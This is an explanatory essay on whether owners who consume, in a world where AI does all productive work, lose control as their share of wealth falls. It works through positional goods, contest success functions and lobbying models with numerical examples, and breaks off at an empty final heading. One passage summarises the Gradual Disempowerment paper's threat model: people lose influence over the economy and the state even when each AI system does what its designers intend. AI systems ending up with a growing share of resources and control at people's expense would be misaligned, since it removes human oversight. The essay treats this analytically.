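# Absolute and relative wealth: whether owners who consume lose control as their share falls

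## What makes a good positional, and how can an owner grow richer while losing share?

Absolute wealth is the amount of resources a person or group holds, and a share is that amount divided by everyone's total resources. The two often rise and fall together, but they don't have to. Economists, philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which one determines what people can get. Absolute wealth seems to determine whether someone can get food and shelter, but other people's holdings also affect who can get a seafront plot or a seat in parliament.

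In a hypothetical future, AI systems do nearly all productive work, and each faithfully serves its owner, the person or group whose instructions it carries out and whose wealth it manages. Owners differ only in what they do with their returns. A consuming owner spends much of the return on present wants such as houses, travel and medicine, while a reinvesting owner puts nearly all of it back into growth. Both get richer every year, but the reinvesting owner's wealth grows faster. The question is whether the consuming owner loses control as the gap widens.

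### A worked example

Suppose the world holds 100 units of resources. One consuming owner has 10, and reinvesting owners have the other 90. All assets earn 10% a year. The consuming owner spends seven of those ten percentage points, so their holdings grow at 3%. The other owners spend almost nothing, so their holdings grow at 10%. After *t* years, the consuming owner has 10 × 1.03^*t* units and the rest have 90 × 1.10^*t*.

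| Year | Consuming owner (units) | Everyone else (units) | Consuming owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 13.4 | 233 | 5.4% |
| 25 | 20.9 | 975 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 43.8 | 10,565 | 0.41% |

After fifty years the owner is more than four times as rich and can spend about 3.1 units a year, up from 0.7 at the start. The owner's share has fallen from 10% to about 0.4%, even though nobody took anything from them. If the owner had reinvested all the returns, the fortune would have grown to about 1,174 units and the share would still be 10%.

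Paul Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, described the mechanism with a deliberately naive model, where whoever controls resources in one period controls what those resources produce in the next. Non-investors' share gradually falls until people with extremely patient values hold the great majority of resources, after which the distribution barely changes. Christiano considers the model untenable as a description of the world so far, since long-term savers plainly do not dominate the economy. He thinks this is because people have always been the most important resource, and nobody who is rich today can own the next generation. Whoever builds machines, however, can usually keep them. He thought it plausible, "though very far from certain", that human-level machine intelligence would bring the world much closer to the naive model.

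Others expect shares to freeze straight away. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from Rudolf L's blog, No Set Gauge, that once AI does all the work, including entrepreneurship, everyone will have about equally good AI investment advice, earn the same return, and keep the same relative position. But equal returns make fortunes grow equally only if owners save at the same rate. A commenter on Rudolf L's essay argued that people discount future benefits at different rates, so those with lower discount rates slowly gain influence.

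That last step, from wealth to influence, needs its own argument. A shrinking share harms the consuming owner only if the owner wants goods that are allocated by share of wealth.

### What "positional" means

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He never defined it precisely, and several definitions now circulate. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) reconstructs Hirsch's concept as a scarce good whose supply can't be expanded much, at least for some years, without making the good worse. In what Hirsch called the material part of the economy, rising productivity turns one generation's luxuries into the next generation's ordinary purchases. This does not happen in the positional part. For example, nobody can paint another Old Master, an undiscovered holiday spot loses its appeal when enough people find it, and a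 status symbol no longer confers status once everyone has it.

Growth raises the demand for positional goods without raising the supply, and Hirsch saw three possible results. The good may become crowded, as suburbs do. Its price may rise as more people bid for it. Or the requirements for getting it may increase, as when candidates for the same leadership jobs need ever longer educations. When people compete for a good, their access depends on how much they have of something else, usually money, compared with others. If two houses come up for sale in an attractive neighbourhood, the two highest bidders get them, and the third bidder misses out even if he is richer than he was last year.

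Tyssedal points out that competition for positional goods need not be strictly zero-sum. A builder can sometimes add a few houses to a suburb without spoiling it, and a new road can ease congestion in the long run. Technology can also make some goods no longer positional. Hirsch drew on the economist Roy Harrod, who in 1958 listed mansions that need a large staff among the things the majority could never have. If obedient machines were the staff, most people might well be able to have such mansions, though the most desirable part of New York would still be out of their reach.

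Robert Frank, the economist who has probably done most with the idea, gave it a different meaning, based on comparison rather than supply. In *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985), he observed that people see their acquaintances' cars but not their insurance policies, and that other people's example has more force where it is visible. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he reserves the term for goods whose value to us depends most on what others around us have. He imagines a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. He then imagines a choice between four weeks of holiday while others have six, and two weeks while others have one. He says most people choose the smaller house but the longer holiday, so housing is positional in his sense and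 holidays are much less so.

These are hypothetical choices about satisfaction, and they are weak evidence about control. Frank's comparison with an arms race is more relevant to control. A nation may feel some discomfort if it consumes less than its rival, but it may lose its independence if it has fewer arms. So both nations shift resources from consumption into weapons, and neither ends up safer.

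In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, Ugo Pagano narrows the term further. He would exclude naturally scarce goods such as unspoilt resorts, because one person can enjoy them without anyone else's involvement, and people with equal means could share them equally. Power and status, however, require other people. Nobody can dominate unless somebody else is dominated, so every positive amount of power comes with a negative amount for another person. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can consume neither power nor status until Friday arrives.

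Pagano uses *t* for the amount of a good that reaches one person when another consumes one unit of it. For a private good such as bread, *t* is 0. For a pure public good it is +1, since everyone gets the full benefit. For a pure positional good it is −1. National security can be both public and positional, with *t* at +1 for fellow citizens and −1 for the citizens of a rival state. A person's total amount of a good is what they buy plus *t* times what everyone else buys.

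In the running example, if every owner spends 1% of wealth on a good for which *t* is −1, the consuming owner at first buys 0.1 units and the others buy 0.9, so the owner's net position is −0.8. Fifty years later the owner buys 0.44 units, the others buy about 105.7, and the net position is −105.2. The owner is far worse placed despite spending more than four times as much on power. Buying no power doesn't help either, because the owner still receives the negative amounts that others' purchases create. This is why Pagano expects people to overinvest in positional goods, just as they underinvest in public ones.

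The weak point is the assumption that *t* is exactly −1. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read 2011) discusses the long dispute over whether one party's gain in power must be another's equal loss. The answer depends largely on what one means by power. An owner with 43.8 units can build and explore more than an owner with 10, and in ordinary speech that is more power, even if there is no Friday. Pagano's account fits the narrower case in which two owners want incompatible things and only one can prevail, which is the case that matters when people worry about losing control.

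### Four ways to get something

A positional good is, broadly, one for which supply or value makes what an owner gets depend on their holdings relative to others'. A threshold good is one that an owner can secure with a fixed absolute amount of resources. Goods can be positional through at least three mechanisms, and a shrinking share affects a consuming owner quite differently under each.

The first is sale by price when supply is fixed. Suppose every owner offers the same fraction of wealth for a fixed stock of something. The consuming owner can buy a tenth of the stock in year 0 but only 0.41% in year 50, because the price has risen about 106-fold and the owner's wealth only 4.4-fold. This is the clearest case of an owner's share of total wealth deciding the outcome, but it applies only to owners who still have to buy. An owner who bought a tenth in year 0 and never sold still has that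 tenth, provided the property right holds.

Contests such as lawsuits, elections and wars work differently, because the losers don't get back the resources they spent. The value of a small budget depends on how spending affects the chance of winning, which economists describe with a formula called a contest function. Under some of these formulas, a poorer rival has a fair chance of winning, and under others almost none.

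Rank depends only on order. Tyssedal quotes Frank's remark that the top places in any ranking are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". Rank can also move separately from share. In the example, the consuming owner's share is the same over time whether the other 90 units belong to a single reinvesting owner or to ninety people with one unit each. With one other owner, the consuming owner starts and ends second of two. With ninety, the consuming owner starts as the richest person in the world, stays richest for thirty-five years, and then drops to last place within a single year as all ninety go past.

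A falling share doesn't matter for a threshold good. Suppose five units pay for a lifetime of good food, housing and medical care. The consuming owner had twice that amount in year 0 and has almost nine times that amount in year 50. If everything the owner cares about were like this, the fall in share from 10% to 0.41% would make no difference to them.

How much of life is positional depends partly on how rich everyone is. Hirsch thought that as growth satisfied basic needs, people would turn to wanting suburban homes, leisure land and superior jobs, which growth could not multiply. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) similarly predicts that as societies become richer, zero-sum contests will become more prominent and the ordinary mutual gains of markets less so. In a world growing at 10% a year, this would presumably happen quickly. But a consuming owner need not compete. If they are content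 with threshold goods, they lose nothing they wanted when others bid for the best address.

### Wanting status and needing leverage

People who aren't envious can also have reason to mind a falling share. Some people want status for its own sake, while others don't value status itself but need relative resources to get something else. Andrew Postlewaite, Mailath and Cole model this second kind of concern in *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth Into Economic Models*. The people in their model get no direct satisfaction from relative standing, but they care about it because it affects which ordinary goods they end up consuming.

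Frank gives the example of parents who don't keep pace with local spending on housing. Their children end up in below-average schools, even if the parents feel no envy. He concludes that positional arms races would continue even if teaching against envy succeeded completely. Hirsch's concept supports a stronger claim, which Tyssedal stresses, that wasteful competition can arise even if nobody cares about status, so long as some desirable things are fixed in supply.

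For instrumental cases like these, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's definition works well. They call a good positional when its value to the holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution of that good, and their examples include legal representation and political input. A lawyer who would have won a case last year may lose it this year because the other side has hired a better one. Tyssedal argues that such goods often matter because people use them to compete for something else in fixed supply, such as jobs or power. If that is right, wealth is positional to the extent that the things its owner wants from it are positional. A modest owner can still need leverage, for instance to stop a neighbour's project or to keep a law that protects small fortunes.

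*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any revolt by machines. It argues that these institutions serve people tolerably well largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens much less. What the paper calls relative disempowerment resembles the consuming owner's predicament. People keep substantial wealth and purchasing power while the economy booms, but they have less and less say over where its resources go. The paper argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

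The parallel is only partial. Kulveit and colleagues contrast humans with AI systems that command a growing share of resources, whereas every growing fortune in the example belongs to a person. Owners who consume and owners who reinvest also both lose the leverage they had as workers and soldiers, so that loss cannot explain why one would lose control to the other. In both cases, though, people can be rich and increasingly marginal at the same time.

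Their harsher scenario, absolute disempowerment, also applies to threshold goods. In it, competition for land, energy and raw materials makes even necessities unaffordable for humans, although the economy is producing more than ever. Five units pay for a lifetime of food only at today's prices. If reinvesting owners bid up the price of the land and energy used to grow food, the number of units needed rises with their wealth, and food becomes positional too.

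## When does influence depend on share and when on amount?

A contest function relates rivals' spending to their chances of winning a prize, or to how they divide it. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, counted battles, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings as such contests. There are several contest functions, and a consuming owner's prospects differ greatly between them.

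### The ratio form

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the most popular formula in his work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a favour, such as a monopoly, instead of producing something. If rival *i* puts in *x*ᵢ, then

chance of *i* winning = *x*ᵢ^*r* / (sum of every rival's *x*^*r*)

The exponent *r* measures how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. At *r* = 0 spending makes no difference, and at *r* = 1 the contest is a raffle in which each unit spent buys one ticket. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, review a result by Baye and Hoppe that shows how such a raffle can arise in practice. Firms pay for research trials, each trial produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Each trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the trials.

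Now multiply everyone's resources by the same number *c*:

(*c* *x*ᵢ)^*r* / sum of (*c* *x*)^*r* = *c*^*r* *x*ᵢ^*r* / (*c*^*r* × sum of *x*^*r*) = *x*ᵢ^*r* / sum of *x*^*r*

The *c* cancels, so nobody's chance changes. Since *c* can be any positive number, it can be one divided by the world's total resources, which turns every amount into a share. Under the ratio form, then, the odds depend only on shares, and they would stay the same if everyone became a hundred times richer. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the formula from general requirements. The key one is that a contest between two rivals should depend only on what those two put in. If scale must not matter either, the ratio form follows.

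In the running example, suppose that all the other owners act as one rival and that both sides put in everything they have. At *r* = 1 the consuming owner's chance equals their share, so it falls from 10% to 0.41% over fifty years. At *r* = 2 it starts at 1.2% and ends at about 0.002%. At *r* = ½ it starts at 25% and ends at about 6%. The owner's chance falls in all three cases, but it falls more slowly when spending is less decisive.

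Unless *r* = 1, the consuming owner's chance depends on whether the other owners are treated as one rival or many. If ninety separate owners hold one unit each and *r* = 2, the consuming owner starts with a 53% chance, because squaring favours the largest single fortune. After fifty years the chance is about 0.15%, still far higher than against a united bloc. At *r* = ½ the consuming owner does worse against ninety small rivals than against one large one.

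### When only the gap matters

Hirshleifer disliked one implication of the ratio form. A side that puts in nothing loses everything, provided the opponent puts in anything at all. He proposed an alternative in which the chance depends on the difference between the two efforts. If one side puts in *x* and the other *y*, then

chance of the first side = 1 / (1 + e^(*b*(*y* − *x*)))

where *b* measures how sensitive the outcome is to the gap. Adding 50 units to both sides changes nothing here, but doubling both sides changes a lot. Take *b* = 0.02, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted. With 10 units against 90, the owner has about a 17% chance. Double both fortunes and the gap grows from 80 to 160, which cuts the chance to about 4%. Multiply both by ten and the chance is about one in nine million, although the owner has held 10% of all wealth throughout. So general growth hurts the smaller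 side even when shares stay constant, and an owner who reinvested every year to protect their share would lose anyway.

Whether this is plausible depends on how luck affects the contest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey derivations in which each side's performance combines effort and luck, and the better performance wins. If luck multiplies effort, a suitable distribution of luck gives the ratio form. If luck adds a random amount to effort, and that amount doesn't get larger as efforts grow, the difference form can result. It seems doubtful that the random amount would stay the same size over fifty years of 10% growth, because two litigants who each spend a hundred times as much as their predecessors probably face bigger surprises too. If *b* shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the economy, the difference form depends on shares again. *New contest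 success functions* (2014) characterises a family of formulas between the two forms.

Under the difference form, a poor contestant keeps some chance even without fighting. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, *b* is 0.04, one side values the prize at 400 units and the other at 100. The side that values it more spends about 66 units, and the other side's best reply is to spend nothing. It still gets 6.7% of the prize. He thought this suited conflicts with refuges and poor information, or with a tired victor who can't find and carry off all the spoils. When both sides value the prize at 100, neither spends anything, because a first unit of effort would raise a side's chance by one percentage point, which is worth exactly one unit. Under the ratio form this peace can't hold, because a side that spends even the smallest amount against zero takes the whole prize.

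### Winning by a little, and having enough

In an all-pay auction the highest spender wins for certain and the losers don't get their money back, so a tiny lead can decide the outcome. Jia and colleagues describe it as the limit of the ratio form as *r* goes to infinity, and note that economists have applied it to lobbying, patent races and political campaigns. In the version of the example with ninety separate reinvesting owners, the consuming owner has 28.14 units in year 35 and each rival has 28.10. If everyone puts in everything, the consuming owner wins that year but can't win a year later, when each rival is slightly ahead. In the raffle at *r* = 1, the owner's chance falls only from 1.1% to 1.0% over the same year.

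A united bloc can outbid the owner from the start, even if the owner spends their whole fortune. Doing so takes 11% of the bloc's wealth in year 0 but only 0.4% in year 50.

Real bidders would hold back some of their money and try to be unpredictable. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) restates the classic result for two bidders with no budget limits. The bidder who values the prize more expects a net gain equal to the difference between the two valuations, and the other expects to gain nothing. With valuations of 400 and 100, the first bidder expects to gain 300. Budget limits make the outcome harder to predict. Liu, Qin and Wang (2025) found in *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* that there may be no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to depart from.

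At the other extreme are contests in which spending beyond a certain amount adds little. Economists also use other increasing functions in place of Tullock's *x*^*r*, so suppose we use *x*/(*x* + 5), which reaches half its maximum at five units and then levels off. A tribunal that allows each side two days of argument might work roughly like this, because a side that has hired a good lawyer for both days has little left to buy. With this function, the consuming owner's chance against a single rival *rises* from 41% to 47% over the fifty years, even though their share collapses. Against ninety separate rivals, however, it falls from about 4% to 1%. That is close to one in ninety-one, because by then money makes almost no difference and the owner is one of ninety-one contestants.

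| Form | Year 0 (10 v. 90) | Year 50 (43.8 v. 10,565) | Year 50 had the owner reinvested (1,174 v. 10,565) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, *r* = ½ | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Ratio, *r* = 1 | 10% | 0.41% | 10% |
| Ratio, *r* = 2 | 1.2% | 0.002% | 1.2% |
| Difference, *b* = 0.02 | 17% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| All-pay, everything bid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturating, *x*/(*x* + 5) | 41% | 47% | 50% |

The last column shows how fifty years of saving would have affected the owner's chance. Under the ratio form, saving would have preserved the original chance. It would have added about three percentage points under the saturating form and nothing under the difference form or the all-pay auction.

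A contest can also depend on amount at first and on share later. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss a formula that allows for a draw by adding a constant to the denominator. They suggest treating the constant as the effort of "Nature", a third party whose victory means that nobody wins. Suppose *r* = 1 and the constant is 10,000 units. As long as the constant is much larger than both fortunes, the owner's chance is roughly their own effort divided by 10,000, so it depends on the amount and hardly at all on the share. The chance rises from 0.10% in year 0 to 0.21% in year 50. By then the others' wealth has passed 10,000 units, and by year 75 the owner's chance has fallen to 0.07%. A hard technical problem might work this way, with success depending at first on whether you can solve it and later on whether you can solve it before someone else does.

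So far, each unit has counted equally, whoever spends it. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) adds a weight for built-in advantages, such as favourable geography in a war or, in a lawsuit, a court that is good at recognising the truth. Suppose this weight makes each unit the consuming owner spends count as much as nine spent by the others. At *r* = 1, the owner's chance is then 50% at the start and 3.6% after fifty years. A fixed advantage raises the owner's odds by a factor that doesn't grow over time, so it can't offset a share that keeps falling.

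None of this shows which formula applies where. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of the formulas for armed conflict. The formulas are hard to estimate partly because people decide how much to spend based on how they expect the contest to go.

### Wealth is not effort

The percentages above assume that everyone spends all their wealth on the contest, which hardly anyone does. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to spend a larger fraction of their wealth on the contest. He thought this helped explain why politics redistributes income from rich to poor.

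Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a simple model of the paradox. Two sides each divide their resources between arms and production, and the winner takes the combined output. Suppose *r* = 1 and the sides have 60 and 40 units. Each puts 25 into arms, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 62.5% of the poorer side's, and each wins half the time. They choose the same amount because both are fighting over the same total output, so each gains as much, and gives up as much, as the other by adding a unit of arms.

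This result holds only if the poorer side has more than a third as much as the richer side, and the consuming owner starts with a ninth. With that little, the owner's best plan in the model is to put all 10 units into arms, and the others' best reply is to put in about 21.6 of their 90. The owner then wins 32% of the time. By year 50, the owner puts in 43.8 units against about 638 and has a 6.4% chance of winning. In both years the owner's chance is the square root of their share, which is much higher than the share itself but still falls as the share does. The owner also has to spend their whole fortune on arms to get these odds, which is an unlikely choice for someone who wants to spend it on houses and holidays.

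Most disputes are over something smaller than the entire economy. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyse a contest over a prize of fixed value. At *r* = 1, with equally effective spending, each side spends a quarter of the prize's value and wins half the time, however unequal their fortunes, as long as the poorer side can afford it. If the prize is worth 100 units, that means spending 25. In year 0 the consuming owner has 10, spends it all and has a 32% chance of winning. By year 50 they can afford the 25 and have an even chance, though their share of total wealth is much smaller.

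If the prize instead grows with the economy, always equalling everyone's combined wealth, the owner's chance in year 50 is back down to 6.4%. So with the same contest function, influence can depend on amount when the prize is fixed and on share when the prize keeps pace with total wealth. If the prize is so valuable that both sides spend everything they have, their rewards are proportional to their wealth. When one side has 10 units and the other has 90, the prize must be worth at least 1,000 units for both to spend everything.

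The two sides may also value the prize differently. At *r* = 1, if neither runs out of money, each side's spending is proportional to what winning is worth to it. Suppose that in year 50 the consuming owner spends 20% of their 43.8 units, or about 8.8, and the others spend 0.1% of their 10,565, or about 10.6. The owner then has a chance of winning of 8.8/(8.8 + 10.6), or about 45%, while holding 0.41% of the world's wealth. These amounts are the best choices for both sides if winning is worth about 35 units to the owner, or four-fifths of their fortune, and about 43 to the others, or 0.4% of theirs. A dispute over a dam that would flood the owner's estate could have stakes like these.

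In a dispute over a 1% tax on all wealth, the owner stands to lose 1% of 43.8 units and the others 1% of 10,565. Both sides have the same stake relative to their wealth, so they spend the same fraction of it, and the owner's chance of winning is again 0.41%.

Highly decisive contests also remove most of the benefit of fighting harder. With the same 8.8 and 10.6 units, the owner's chance of winning is 41% at *r* = 2, 13% at *r* = 10 and zero in an all-pay auction. In a handbook chapter also titled *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith likewise say that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

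Finally, the others may decide to match the owner's determination. If they raise their spending from 0.1% of their wealth to 1%, the owner's chance drops from 45% to about 8%. Even if the owner then spends all 43.8 units, that chance recovers only to 29%. The owner's good odds depended on the others not caring much about the outcome, and each year the others can match the owner's spending with a smaller fraction of their wealth.

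## Does lobbying reward a large budget or a larger one than the opponents'?

Lobbying differs from a simple contest because an official can refuse both sides. The two best-known economic theories of interest groups make different assumptions about that official, and they predict different outcomes for an owner who consumes.

### Pushing against rivals or paying a politician

*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models groups that push government in opposite directions. A group's outcome depends on how efficiently it and its opponents produce pressure, how many people each group contains, and how much the resulting taxes and subsidies waste, meaning losses to one group that nobody gains. More waste makes taxpayers apply more pressure and gives subsidised groups less reason to apply it.

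*Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (Bullock, 2008) describes government in this theory as a type of "machine" that has no aims of its own and responds to both groups' spending. In its simulation of a farm subsidy, farmers spend about $50 on politics and taxpayers about $41. The subsidy costs taxpayers $42 and brings farmers under $35, so both groups end up worse off than if neither could lobby. The farmers can't just stop spending, because policy would then shift against them.

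Relative pressure matters here, but that doesn't necessarily mean the transfer depends only on each side's share of total spending. It would under the ratio form, but Bullock's machine follows a different formula, in which doubling both budgets raises the transfer from about $42 to $57 even though the shares stay the same.

The evidence that interest groups respond to each other, as Becker supposed, is mixed at best. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando studied pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. She found that groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but found no evidence that they also responded to pressure from the other side.

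Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, give the politician something to want. Applied to trade policy, their model has a politician who maximises

*C* + *a* × *W*

where *C* is total contributions, *W* is general welfare (everyone's gains minus everyone's losses, in money), and *a* is how many units of contributions the politician would give up for one unit of welfare. Each group promises a payment that depends on which policy the politician picks. A group that fails to get its policy can therefore keep its money, which makes this more like an ordinary auction than like the contests in which losers pay too.

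Suppose the reinvesting owners want to build a dam that is worth 12 units to them and costs everybody else 16, so welfare falls by 4. With *a* = 2, the politician needs 8 units to make up for that loss. If nobody bids against the dam, the reinvesting owners pay slightly more than 8 and gain nearly 4. Their total wealth doesn't matter, as long as they can make the payment.

Now let the consuming owner, whose estate lies in the valley, bid to stop it.

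| Consuming owner's loss from the dam | Dam's supporters pay | Consuming owner pays | Does the dam go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount, but the owner makes no bid | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | No |

In the second row, the owner offers up to 3 units, so the supporters must pay 8 + 3 = 11. In the third row, they would have to pay 13 for something worth 12. They can offer at most 4 beyond the politician's 8, so the owner wins by offering slightly more than 4.

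Four units is 40% of the consuming owner's wealth in year 0, when they have 10, but about 9% in year 50, when they have 43.8. If the dam stays the same size, the owner is better placed to stop it in year 50 than in year 0, whatever has happened to their share.

As with a contest over a growing prize, the result reverses if the projects grow with the economy. If the dam were a hundred times larger, it would bring its supporters 1,200 units and cost others 1,600, and the supporters would have to pay 800 to win over the politician. The owner would have to bid more than 400 to stop it. Even if the estate had grown in value to 22 units, a bid of 22 would only raise what the supporters must pay from 800 to 822.

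In another reading of the model, which Bullock sets out, the politician acts as if each unit of gain or loss counted *a* times for groups that don't lobby and *a* + 1 times for groups that do. If *a* = 2, organising raises a group's weight from 2 to 3, and a group ten times richer gets the same 3. If every group lobbies, their weights are equal again, so policy is the same as if nobody had lobbied, although the groups may still have to pay.

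This is encouraging for a small owner who is organised, but the model sets no limit on budgets. It also measures welfare in money, so even a politician who cares only about general welfare favours whoever has more money at stake.

Farmers also pay much less when taxpayers don't lobby against them. Bullock chose *a* = 2.54 so that his version of this model would produce the same farm subsidy as the Becker version. Without opposition from taxpayers, farmers need to pay the politician only about $19, to compensate for $7.38 of waste at 2.54 times its value. This leaves them about $16 ahead, whereas they finish about $16 behind in the Becker version, where taxpayers also lobby.

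*Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman, 2000) reports a test of the model by Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi, using data on US trade barriers. The model fitted the data, and policymakers appeared to put a high weight, *a*, on general welfare. If *a* were 50, for example, organising would raise a group's weight only from 50 to 51, and the 12-unit dam would need 200 units of contributions. A consuming owner facing such a politician would have little to fear from harmful projects, however rich their backers were.

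### Who manages to organise

Both theories assume that groups can raise money. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that many can't. If a lobby wins a tax cut for an industry, every firm gets it, including those that paid nothing. So each firm would rather let the others pay, and a large group may do nothing even when all its members want the same thing.

A member will pay for a whole campaign alone only if

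member's fraction of the group's gain × group's total gain > cost of the campaign

In the version of the running example with ninety separate reinvesting owners, suppose a change in the law would bring them 9 units altogether, and a campaign for it costs one unit. None of the ninety will pay for it, because each would gain only 0.1. The consuming owner has good reason to spend one unit opposing the change if it would cost them 2. A single wealthy owner can therefore beat a group with nine times as much money if the group raises none for the campaign.

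This protection may not last. By year 50 each of the ninety has about 117 units, so a change worth a tenth of their wealth brings each nearly 12. If a campaign still costs one unit, any of them could pay for it alone and come out well ahead. The consuming owner would then lose the advantage because the opponents had grown richer in absolute terms, even if each opponent's fraction of the group's gain had not changed. But if the cost of campaigning rises as fast as their wealth, they remain as disorganised as before.

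Olson also noticed that in small groups the biggest member tends to pay a disproportionate share of the cost, while smaller members benefit. He called this a "surprising tendency" for the small to exploit the great. A consuming owner who wants the same law as far richer owners do might therefore get it for nothing, but will have difficulty if they want a different one.

Olson's examples come from American business. The National Association of Manufacturers had a few thousand members, but about 5% of them supplied half the money. Single industries, which had few firms, won tariffs and tax loopholes. Business as a whole had the usual problems of a large group, and it failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social-welfare legislation. If Olson is right, reinvesting owners would be most dangerous on narrow questions where a few of them have a lot to gain.

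Decline can even help a group to lobby. In *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud discuss the "losers' paradox", that declining industries get a disproportionate share of government support. They argue that favours to a growing industry attract new firms, which compete the gains away, whereas new firms stay out of a declining one. Its existing firms keep what they win, so they lobby harder. The argument applies to a consuming owner only where newcomers can't share in the favour, as with an exemption for one old estate.

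### Ninety-eight disputes in Washington

Famous lobbying victories are a poor guide to how often money wins, so Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied a random sample of American lobbying in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They drew organisations from federal disclosure reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each about the latest issue they were working on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade relations with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped the participants into 214 "sides" by the outcome they wanted, and followed each issue for about four years.

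The richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how the researchers measured resources. None of their measures, which included campaign contributions, lobbying expenditure and staff, had a correlation as high as 0.10 with an individual group's success. According to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources account for less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

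One reason is that rich groups attract rich opponents. Another is that they often have poor allies, who by definition get the same result. Telephone companies, for instance, paid for an entire campaign against a 3% excise tax and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to join it, but they lost. When coalitions are this mixed, the wealth of individual groups can't predict much.

Baumgartner and colleagues also measured each side's resources relative to its opponents'. After allowing for other influences, such as the position of the president's administration, they found that the better-resourced side had an advantage after two years. After four years the advantage was weaker for sides defending existing policy and had disappeared for sides seeking change. Relative resources were still a better predictor than raw totals, which predicted almost nothing. This fits Becker better than the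 view that a given budget buys a given policy.

But most of these disputes were between sides with roughly similar resources. By year 50 in the running example, the reinvesting owners have 241 times as much as the consuming owner, and we can't infer what happens at that ratio from a weak effect among near-equals.

The study does include some lopsided disputes. In one, drug companies had far more resources than the groups that wanted to let African countries override patents on AIDS drugs through compulsory licences. Congress dropped the provision, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. More generally, the researchers estimated a 24% chance of policy change within two years when the administration wasn't defending existing policy, and 6% when it was. An ally in the right office can help more than a large budget, though it's hard to know how much a budget helps in getting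 such an ally.

### The advantage of existing law

People who wanted policy to stay the same won most consistently. After four years, policy hadn't changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27.

This seems good for a consuming owner, who would mostly want to keep existing property rights. It also makes the weak correlations harder to interpret. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans, where banks collected fees on loans that the federal government guaranteed. The banks already had the arrangement they wanted, so they only needed to keep Congress from changing it. Money may have a large effect on which laws exist but little effect on how they change next. A consuming owner who helped write the laws while holding 10% of all wealth might keep benefiting from them long after losing that share.

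The study supports an advantage that lasts for years, but not one that lasts for generations. Policy was unchanged on 68 issues after the first two years, and ten of those changed during the next two. If about 15% of the remaining issues changed in every two-year period, only about 2% would still be unchanged after fifty years. This is only a rough guide to how long the advantage would last, because some of the changes would favour the consuming owner and most laws attract less lobbying than these did.

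### Do the rich get the policies they want?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They compared the preferences of people at the middle of the income distribution with those of people at the 90th percentile, and included the positions of powerful interest groups. After controlling for the preferences of the affluent and the positions of interest groups, they found that the preferences of middle-income people made almost no difference. The chance of adoption rose from about 18% when one in five affluent people supported a change to about 45% when four in five did.

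Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the rich and the middle were on the same side of about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens had answered an earlier criticism of this kind by arguing that people who get what they want only because the affluent want it too have no influence of their own. That seems right about power, but a consuming owner who mainly cares about results might be content as long as the affluent want the same things.

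The study provides less evidence about share than people often suppose. The 90th percentile is a rank, and somebody there in 1981 could still be there in 2002 with a larger or smaller share of national income. That rank is also far below the very rich. The measure of interest groups compares how many are for and against a policy, without including their budgets.

Gilens's findings and Baumgartner's can both be true. The Sunlight Foundation (2014), in *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox*, suggested that the positions of a few entrenched groups affect which policies pass, while the total spending on each side cancels out. If so, belonging to the top tier is what helps, and an owner whose rank is falling would have reason to worry about losing that place even if spending the most won no individual dispute.

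### Small sums and the price of being heard

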